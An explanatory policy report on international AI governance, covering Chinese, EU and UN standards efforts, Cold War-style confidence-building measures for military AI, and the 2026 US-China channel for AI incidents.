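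Beijing wants governments and the UN to have a larger role. In its July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, China called for standards work through ISO, the IEC and ITU, and for more help to developing countries. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi used that year's summit in South Korea to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that could set governance rules.

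Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The agreement's stated aims, chiefly that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, are far too broad to serve as a technical specification. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes the body as China's response to the Global South (developing countries).

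According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and said China would work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. At a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. The Daily Jagran (2026) presents these as an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems.

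Such offers may do more to spread Chinese standards than any declaration. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese tools and builds its services on Chinese models will find it easier to accept Chinese formats and tests. Many governments need the help. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel, said that developing countries generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting, the state news agency Xinhua reported (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). He added that China was helping to fill the gap through the UN.

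China's influence is easiest to see in ITU. ITU's members are governments, most of them from developing countries, so Chinese ministries can act there directly. In March 2025 ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and agents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads an effort to turn it into a working test system. Stokel-Walker also describes two new ITU groups. Chinese experts lead the one on robots and other physical AI. The one on verifying the identity of AI agents has support from Huawei and China Mobile, but also from the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

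Stokel-Walker treats this as evidence that China has understood the value of standards bodies better than other countries. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs ITU's cybersecurity standards group, complained that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while his Chinese colleagues had planned and organized. ITU recommendations are voluntary, however, so American developers can ignore F.748.44 as long as their customers do.

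China has less control in ISO. Chinese nationals have headed ISO, the IEC and ITU at different times since 2015, and SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, but China has one vote in the committee, the same as the United States. China lost the ballot on WAPI despite an organized national effort.

As host of the 2026 APEC meeting, Xi avoided an argument over global rules. In his remarks to the leaders, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) called AI an engine of growth and asked for "an open ecosystem for innovation", but he neither mentioned WAICO nor proposed international AI regulation. He raised safety separately with Trump that day, calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Beijing apparently pursues development and standards with many countries but treats the gravest dangers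 as a matter for China and the United States.

### The European Union

The European Union uses standards to support its laws. Its AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. These systems must, for example, be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets those duties.

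European bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but drafters could not rely on it alone for the EU AI Act because it helps an organization manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives. The Act addresses harm to the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people, so CEN and CENELEC began a separate standard for the quality management the Act requires.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the drafters missed that date. Companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026 without finished standards explaining how. In 2026 the EU therefore postponed the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for the risks of frontier AI, had applied since August 2025.

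The postponement weakens Europe's main source of influence. The EU has few frontier developers, so it relies on its large market to spread its rules abroad, and that works only once the rules apply. Until then, a government that wants a ready-made text can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's guidelines or an ITU recommendation. Rushing would also have weakened that influence, because foreign companies and governments would have had little reason to copy standards that European firms could not apply.

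### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has tried to give all countries a common starting point through two new bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses research but does not make rules. AP (2026) reports that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The members include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

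In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposition, while China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so Washington seems to object even to an international body that might shape later rules. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, while the delegate speaking for the EU stressed scientific excellence and independence.

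The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. The main warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of harm is clear. The panel also found that existing governance tools were fragmented and evaluation methods underdeveloped. Its independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed AI companies the panel assesses. The allegation comes from one outlet's investigation, but such claims could make it easier for a reluctant government to dismiss the panel's findings.

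The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to all member states, companies, researchers and civil society. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking helps explain the appeal of Chinese training and open models.

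EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares delegations' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights, and neither did those from Japan and Türkiye. Delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. They agreed most readily on wider access to the technology.

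The Geneva meeting produced contacts and statements of position, and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, said its value lay mainly in participation. It did not cover the systems most likely to be used in a war. In *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledges that the dialogue concerns civilian AI, although the same models and chips have reached the battlefield. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, with another report from the panel.

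### Rival blocs or a thin common core

Standards could divide into blocs, with American allies using one set of tests and China's partners another. Alternatively, the powers could share a small set of definitions and basic procedures while keeping their own rules for everything else.

Some evidence suggests that countries are forming blocs. WAICO gives China an organization of its own, and the United States has been gathering partners too. Four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is not about test methods, but governments that buy the same equipment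 and protect it in the same way may well go on to share standards. Testing has already started to split, since China does not belong to the network of government institutes that ran the joint tests, and a Chinese institute leads the ITU effort.

A further split appeared in November 2026, when a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve Russia's draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, argued that AI should not be a monopoly of selected states or companies. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States complained that the text favored particular technologies, and the EU complained that it prejudged a separate UN process.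 America's allies had voted with China on the scientific panel in February, but several of them joined Washington in objecting to this resolution.

The vote is weaker evidence of blocs than it looks from the count, because Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Many countries also refuse to choose a bloc. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to BRICS and signed the San Francisco declaration. The Daily Jagran reports that India prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform international rules. India has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001.

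Part of a thin common core already exists. American and Chinese delegates both vote on SC 42's vocabulary and management standards. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the UN panel's definition of AI draws on wording from the EU's AI Act and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. He objects that the wording hides the people who design these systems. His criticism also shows how consensus can remove substance from a text, since experts from many countries may more easily accept a definition that assigns no responsibility.

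Washington and Beijing also describe some of AI's dangers in similar terms. Trump wants to manage AI's "bad elements", Xi wants AI under human control, and the two have reportedly reached an unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions, according to VOA. These positions suggest subjects on which a technical standard might be possible, though none of them is a standard itself.

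The most likely result is therefore shared terminology and management procedures, but separate tests and limits for dangerous capabilities. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate and expects countries to fall back on "national frameworks applied globally". This division is poorly suited to preventing escalation, because a government in a crisis needs to know what a rival's system can do, and the standards for assessing that are the most likely to differ.

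### Can test results be translated?

Competing standards might do little harm if experts could translate results from one to the other. Fahrenheit readings in the United States convert exactly to the Celsius used in China because both scales measure the same thing. AI tests are more like two different school exams, whose scores researchers can compare only after enough students have taken both.

Suppose testers run eight openly available models through an American and a Chinese test of hacking skill, and the American score is always about 10 points higher, give or take 4. If a new Chinese model scores 60 on the Chinese test, an American official can expect it to score between 66 and 74 on the American one. That estimate is precise enough to judge whether the model reaches the official's level of concern if that level is 80, but not if it is 70.

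The estimate also depends on the new model resembling the eight earlier ones. It could be wrong if the model is much stronger than any of them, or if its developer has trained it specifically for the Chinese test. Even the friendly governments in the first joint test had to compare code before their scores agreed, and rivals using different questions would need to be at least as open.

Access to models is also uneven. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so American testers can test them directly and need no translation. Leading American companies keep their best models closed, so Chinese officials cannot check them in the same way. Translation would therefore be most useful to Beijing, but it would require American cooperation. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE told the UN summit in July 2026 that "the fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't", referring to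 the layer that would let systems from different jurisdictions work together.

A conversion table between standards cannot reconcile different views of what a model ought to do. An American evaluator may penalize a politically loyal answer that a Chinese regulator requires. But governments that want to avoid a war can leave that dispute unresolved, because they mainly need comparable results on a few narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a power grid or escape its operator's control. Competing standards would do little harm on those questions if both sides had tested some of the same models.

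## Confidence-building measures for AI

Rival governments that cannot compare tests of their AI models can still tell each other what their armed forces are doing, ask about a drone that has crossed a border, or agree on how ships should behave when they meet. Confidence-building measures make such exchanges routine. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four kinds of measure: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on operations or the readiness of forces.

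### How a notification changes a rival's estimate

Suppose a government learns that its neighbor is massing troops and drones near the border. Its officials think there is a 30% chance the neighbor is preparing an attack and a 70% chance it is only holding an exercise. The neighbor then announces an exercise, gives dates and numbers, and invites observers. How much this should reassure them depends on how often a neighbor planning an attack would do the same.

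Suppose a peaceful neighbor gives such notice 90% of the time and a hostile one only 30% of the time, because notice spoils the surprise and observers might see stocks of live ammunition. In 100 cases like this, 63 of the 70 peaceful neighbors and 9 of the 30 hostile ones give notice. A neighbor that gives notice is therefore hostile in 9 cases out of 72, and the estimated chance of attack falls from 30% to 12.5%. If no notice comes, the neighbor is hostile in 21 cases out of 28, and the estimate rises to 75%.

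If giving notice did not disadvantage an attacker, hostile neighbors would do it as often as peaceful ones and the estimate would stay at 30%. A measure is informative only if a state with hostile intent would lose something by imitating it. By Fearon's logic of private information, a rival should ignore any reassurance that an aggressor could offer just as easily.

Messages that would be easy to fake can still help when both governments want to avoid a fight. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road gain nothing by lying about which side they will take. Hotlines and navigation rules rely on this shared interest, so they are better suited to containing an accident than to exposing a planned attack.

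### Three Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, formal messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the link as a two-way telegraph circuit by wire and another by radio.

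Leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. On June 8, 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. A hotline works well for explaining ambiguous military movements but is less useful when the dispute is real. In 1973 the hotline was working, but the United States still raised the alert level of its forces worldwide after Moscow warned that it might intervene alone.

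The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and pilots flew low over the other side's ships. The two governments signed the agreement in May 1972. It requires captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to use agreed signals to announce maneuvers or warn of submarines nearby. Officers from the two navies also met regularly and could raise dangerous encounters in private.

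CNAS refers to the agreement's "perceived success" in reducing the risk of escalation. The word "perceived" is justified, because relations between the superpowers were generally improving when they signed the agreement, and nobody knows how many collisions would have happened without it. The rules also did not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed, though neither side fired.

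The third model grew out of European security talks. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm made the measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. The document now belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia but not China. Members agree to give 42 days' notice of exercises that involve at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Under the 1999 version, each may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three-year period.

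These rules come closest to the costly signal in the example above, because an army that announces its movements six weeks ahead and admits inspectors gives up much of its surprise. But governments can avoid numerical thresholds by declaring figures just below them. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers, and several Western governments believed the true number was much higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces near its border. Russia did not explain them and invaded that month. As the example suggests, Russia's silence was informative, but the request did not prevent the invasion.

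Measures outside Europe have a mixed record too. India and China had several agreements for their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought there in 2020. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced deaths, because both sides mostly avoided firearms, in line with the 1996 and 2005 agreements. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are meant to report each year on their laboratories and research, but Puscas finds these reports scarce and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the larger problem. An honest mistake on a form can also make other governments more suspicious.

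### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have copied parts of these models. In 1998 they set up regular military talks on safety at sea, and in 2014 they agreed on rules of behavior for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but dangerous encounters have continued.

Crisis communication between the United States and China has been worse. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing in China. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In August 2022, Beijing canceled several military dialogues to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon that Washington considered a spying device crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from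 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, reports two explanations for the refusal. One is that Chinese officers see these measures as a disadvantage that makes increasingly brazen American behavior seem normal. The other is that nobody in the Chinese system wants to be blamed for a mistake or bring bad news to a superior.

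The reason calls go unanswered matters for any new hotline, including the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in 2026. If officers fear blame, standing orders on who must answer could help. But if Beijing thinks that uncertainty makes American ships and aircraft keep their distance, it has a reason not to answer, and better equipment will not change that. Not all Chinese officers take this view. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

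### Rules for autonomous vehicles

CNAS proposes a similar agreement for drones and uncrewed ships. States would agree on how these vehicles behave near foreign forces, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and hold military consultations when something goes wrong, perhaps with a hotline. European states once faced a similar problem with warships and privateers, which spent long periods out of reach of their governments. They developed prize law, a set of rules on which ships these vessels could attack, how much force they could use and what they owed a captured crew.

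Such rules would matter most where commanders can't intervene. For example, a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to withdraw, even if the two governments have just agreed to a ceasefire. In 2021 CNAS also argued that machines could not follow a broad instruction such as to defend a territorial claim but avoid starting a war. Current AI models handle such instructions much better, but a rival still cannot know how a model will interpret them.

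The main advantage of an incidents agreement is that rivals can check compliance from outside. Radar and cameras can record how close a drone came to a ship, even if nobody can inspect the drone's code. A country could also begin alone by declaring that its autonomous ships will return fire but never fire first. If every navy adopted this policy and the ships worked as intended, no encounter between autonomous ships would start a battle.

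If uncrewed vehicles may not fire first, a rival might block, jam or seize them without firing a shot. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within a week. States also tend to abandon rules when obeying them becomes too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against firing first could fail in the same way if the side that fires second usually loses. It is more likely to hold in peacetime and early in a crisis.

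CNAS also suggests marking vehicles with paint, lights, flags or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. A ship's crew could then guess whether a drone's sudden turn was a human decision. But such markings are easy to fake. A navy could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous so that it could later blame the software for an attack. Markings made in good faith could also mislead, because many vehicles switch between modes and even their operators have sometimes misunderstood what the vehicles would do. If a rival trusts a marking but misreads it, the result may be more dangerous than having no marking.

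Another option is to keep autonomous vehicles out of certain areas, such as demilitarized zones, airliner routes or waters that two countries claim. Such a ban is easy to observe and would prevent encounters between the vehicles where they would be most dangerous. But governments worry that withdrawing anything from these places will weaken their claims. CNAS expects bans to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have a way to keep their forces apart. The Taiwan Strait is therefore a poor candidate, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably see a ban as a limit on its sovereignty.

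Finally, armed forces could publish how they test AI weapons without publishing the results. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but keeps its own secret. The drawback is that rivals who learn to test their weapons well will also have better weapons. A government that mainly fears an accidental war should probably accept this, but one that expects to fight may prefer that its enemy's weapons remain unreliable.

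### Exchanges that involve AI developers

The Berkeley workshop focused on large general-purpose models. Private companies build most of these, so governments would need their help to carry out many of the measures.

One proposal concerns system cards, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results. Shoker and colleagues want the cards for military systems to also describe how people use those systems. They cite Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but said nothing because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis combat system more than his own judgment. A foreign government that had already read about this tendency to defer to a system might find it easier to believe that such an attack was a mistake.

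Outsiders usually cannot check whether a system card is accurate. A state may exaggerate its model's capabilities in order to deter an enemy, or understate them to hide an advantage. The card may also describe an earlier version of the model than the one in use.

Governments and companies could also share reports of incidents and near misses, as airlines do. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore, partly because its crew had misunderstood new touchscreen controls, and ten sailors died. Other navies with similar controls could learn from a report on that accident. The workshop left open what counts as an AI incident, why anyone would report one, and how to ensure accuracy without exposing trade secrets or users' data. Removing names from the reports would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also remove what a rival most needs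 to know in a crisis, which is whose system was responsible and whether someone ordered the act.

Content provenance addresses a different danger, that a government might act on a fake. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. An industry group called C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has written a standard for attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin and edits. Developers can also put hidden patterns, called watermarks, into the text or images their models produce. A foreign ministry could promise, even without an agreement, to use these tools for everything it publishes.

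Watermarks are easy to defeat. Rewording a text or compressing an image can remove one, and a forger can add one to a genuine recording to make it look artificial. Cryptographic records are harder to defeat, but a missing record proves little, because most genuine videos also lack one. Shoker and colleagues add that states like some technologies because others cannot trace their use.

In joint red-teaming, experts from several countries would try to make a model misbehave and compare what they found. In 2022, Locked Shields, a cyber defense exercise run by a center linked to NATO, brought together more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries, mostly allies and partners. If a rival took part, joint red-teaming would carry the same risks as shared evaluations, and American export rules restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners. Those rules also complicate another idea from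 the workshop, that developers share collections of requests their models should refuse.

Table-top exercises reveal less about the technology. Officials or outside experts talk through an invented crisis, such as an AI agent disabling a foreign port, and explain what they would do at each step. Each side learns how the other handles emergencies and which events it would treat as an attack. Participants might bluff or give away more than they intended. The workshop's members also warned that even simulations are hard to organize when trust is low. Unofficial meetings of academics, known as Track II dialogues, are easier to arrange because they commit nobody to anything, but this also limits what they can achieve.

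### Options for UN members and the Vienna Document

In May 2024 UNIDIR asked government delegates from every UN regional group to rate ten possible measures, some of which had two versions. They gave each one two scores from 1 to 4, one for political acceptability and one for expected impact. The table shows some of the average scores Puscas reports.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
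| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found a national strategy the most acceptable measure. A government can carry one out alone, and it commits the government to little. They expected more from principles for high-risk uses, which might include promises to keep AI out of certain tasks, but found them harder to accept. This fits the theory of costly signals, since a hostile state could also publish a strategy. But the survey is small, the gaps between scores are narrow, and UNIDIR does not identify the countries, so we may learn little from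 it about the United States or China.

The remaining options, each with possible drawbacks, include legal reviews of AI weapons, civilian safety research, common definitions, and cooperation against the spread and misuse of AI. Some governments see a code of conduct as a distraction from the binding treaty on autonomous weapons that they want. A code could also leave a country exposed if it complied while a rival cheated, and CNAS thinks democracies face a greater risk of this because they more often honor the agreements they sign. A UN expert group probably scored low because many forums already exist and small delegations struggle to staff them.

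In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) starts from procedures that European governments already know. He thinks OSCE members are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document while Russia is at war with Ukraine, so he suggests that they voluntarily apply parts of it to AI and that countries elsewhere do the same.

Under existing OSCE rules on defense planning, members exchange information about budgets, equipment, doctrine and training. Miotto would add military AI research, weapons that use AI, and new doctrines for using them. Members could then question each other at OSCE seminars on military doctrine, which chiefs of defense attend. Budget figures may not reveal much, though, because a defense ministry can buy the same AI model for logistics or for choosing targets, and a single budget line would not show which use it was for.

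The rules on hazardous incidents seem more directly useful. If an AI-guided drone strays into a neighbor's airspace because its navigation fails, the owner's designated contact would explain what happened, and the neighbor could ask for more details. Governments could then record the location, type of system and nature of the failure in a shared database. A government could falsely report a malfunction here too, but a neighbor that kept a record would grow suspicious after several similar claims.

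Miotto would also extend the rule that members demonstrate new types of major weapons to each other. An army could show foreign officers how an armored vehicle crosses a field on its own without sharing its software or training data. Many armies would be glad to show off their vehicles this way, which makes the measure realistic but also limits what it proves, since the hosts choose the field and visitors see only what the vehicle does there.

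The Vienna Document has gaps that matter for a conflict over Taiwan. Miotto's weapon categories include tanks, armored vehicles and combat aircraft, but not warships or nuclear command systems. An Asian version would need rules for the sea, where American and Chinese forces meet most often.

### Can these measures work for software?

Inspectors learn less from counting drones than from counting tanks, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, adds that even developers often cannot explain a model's output. She distinguishes measures that deal with capabilities, such as data exchanges, from those that deal with behavior, such as hotlines and regular talks. The usual response to the counting problem is to rely on the measures that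 deal with behavior. Miotto argues that a country whose neighbor sends an AI-guided drone to the border may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there.

That reply is convincing for vehicles but weaker for a program that advises a general or searches foreign networks for weaknesses, because a rival may see nothing until the damage is done. A drone's good behavior in peacetime also does not show how it will behave with its wartime settings. Technical verification might reveal some of what observation misses, but it raises separate problems of access and secrecy.

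Governments also fear that disclosure will expose their weaknesses. If a system card showed that a targeting model performs badly in fog, an enemy would know when to attack. Miotto concludes that states with advanced military AI are unlikely to publish such limits, and experience with cyber weapons supports him. OSCE members agreed on 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016. Research suggests that even unfriendly countries will exchange cyber doctrines, but they resist letting each other observe cyber exercises.

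Supporters reply that states can share procedures while keeping their systems' performance secret. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a government name the officials who must approve a worrying system, or say which capabilities require extra approval. Such disclosures are safe, but a state planning an attack could make them as easily as any other state. The most useful disclosures would hurt an attacker more than they expose a defender. Advance notice of a large drone exercise is a good example, because it gives up the advantage of surprise without revealing anything about flaws in the software.

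The hardest objection to answer is that these measures fail in the crises they were built for. The balloon episode gives reason to doubt that Beijing will answer the phone. Shoker and colleagues hope that joint exercises and shared incident data will gradually persuade each side that answering does not harm its security. This is plausible but untested between the United States and China, and Beijing has suspended military contacts in the past when it was angry.

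Some confidence-building measures, unlike hotlines, work even if no one answers. A drone programmed to stay 500 meters away from foreign ships will keep doing so during a crisis unless its owner changes the rule or the software fails. It can also react fast enough for the automated clash that Brundage describes, in which officials would have no time to make a call. Governments that want this protection should agree on such distances and test them while relations are calm, and keep the hotline as a backup for explaining why a machine broke the rule.

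## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, a line that either government can use to warn the other of a serious event involving its AI systems. Their leaders had first discussed an emergency line for AI three years earlier. By mid-November 2026 neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer the line or what should happen after a warning.

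### From Woodside to Washington

The idea dates to a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times describes the meeting as the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI, and reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced of the need for an emergency line. Officials were to continue the discussions in Geneva in 2024.

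At the Geneva talks, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The newspaper names only American officials, so Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently. Biden and Xi reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima that November, but Sullivan found the incoming Trump team uninterested in continuing the talks.

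Claude Mythos revived interest in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Beijing may therefore have wanted to talk because it had come to fear accidents, or because it hoped negotiations would slow down a rival it could not catch.

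That month, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regarded AI as a race with a single winner. Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed at the Beijing summit to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes them as the first on AI under the Trump administration, and Quartz (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

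The talks took place during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel in those meetings, on the weekend of September 19 and 20. American officials then announced the plan before the two presidents had met.

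The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Late on September 25, the White House published a fact sheet listing the channel among the results. The public record therefore consists of two announcements, with no signed text that sets out duties.

### Two announcements compared

The Chinese foreign ministry published its own account, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes. The two accounts match on almost everything but use different names for the technology.

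| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI), a term both sides reportedly agreed to use | AI |
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on risks and benefits | "China-US AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
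| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The difference in names matters little as long as American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an agent can disable a hospital without being smarter than a human, so if a later administration went back to the older meaning, an official who did not want to send a warning could argue that such an event fell outside the agreement.

A bigger problem is that neither side defined "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Berkowitz adds that nobody had explained what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other.

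Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the two governments were still establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them.

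As interpreted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the plan is for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This leaves a gap for models that anyone can download. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American port, the Chinese developer would probably not know, so Beijing could not warn Washington.

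### The November round

Even the number of rounds is unclear. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) reports that on October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible department. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), counts the September talks as the first round. It names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the chairs, and reports that both sides had confirmed a second round for November 27.

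Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19 and told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither this announcement nor the leaders' unwritten understanding on military decisions defined an incident or set up the line.

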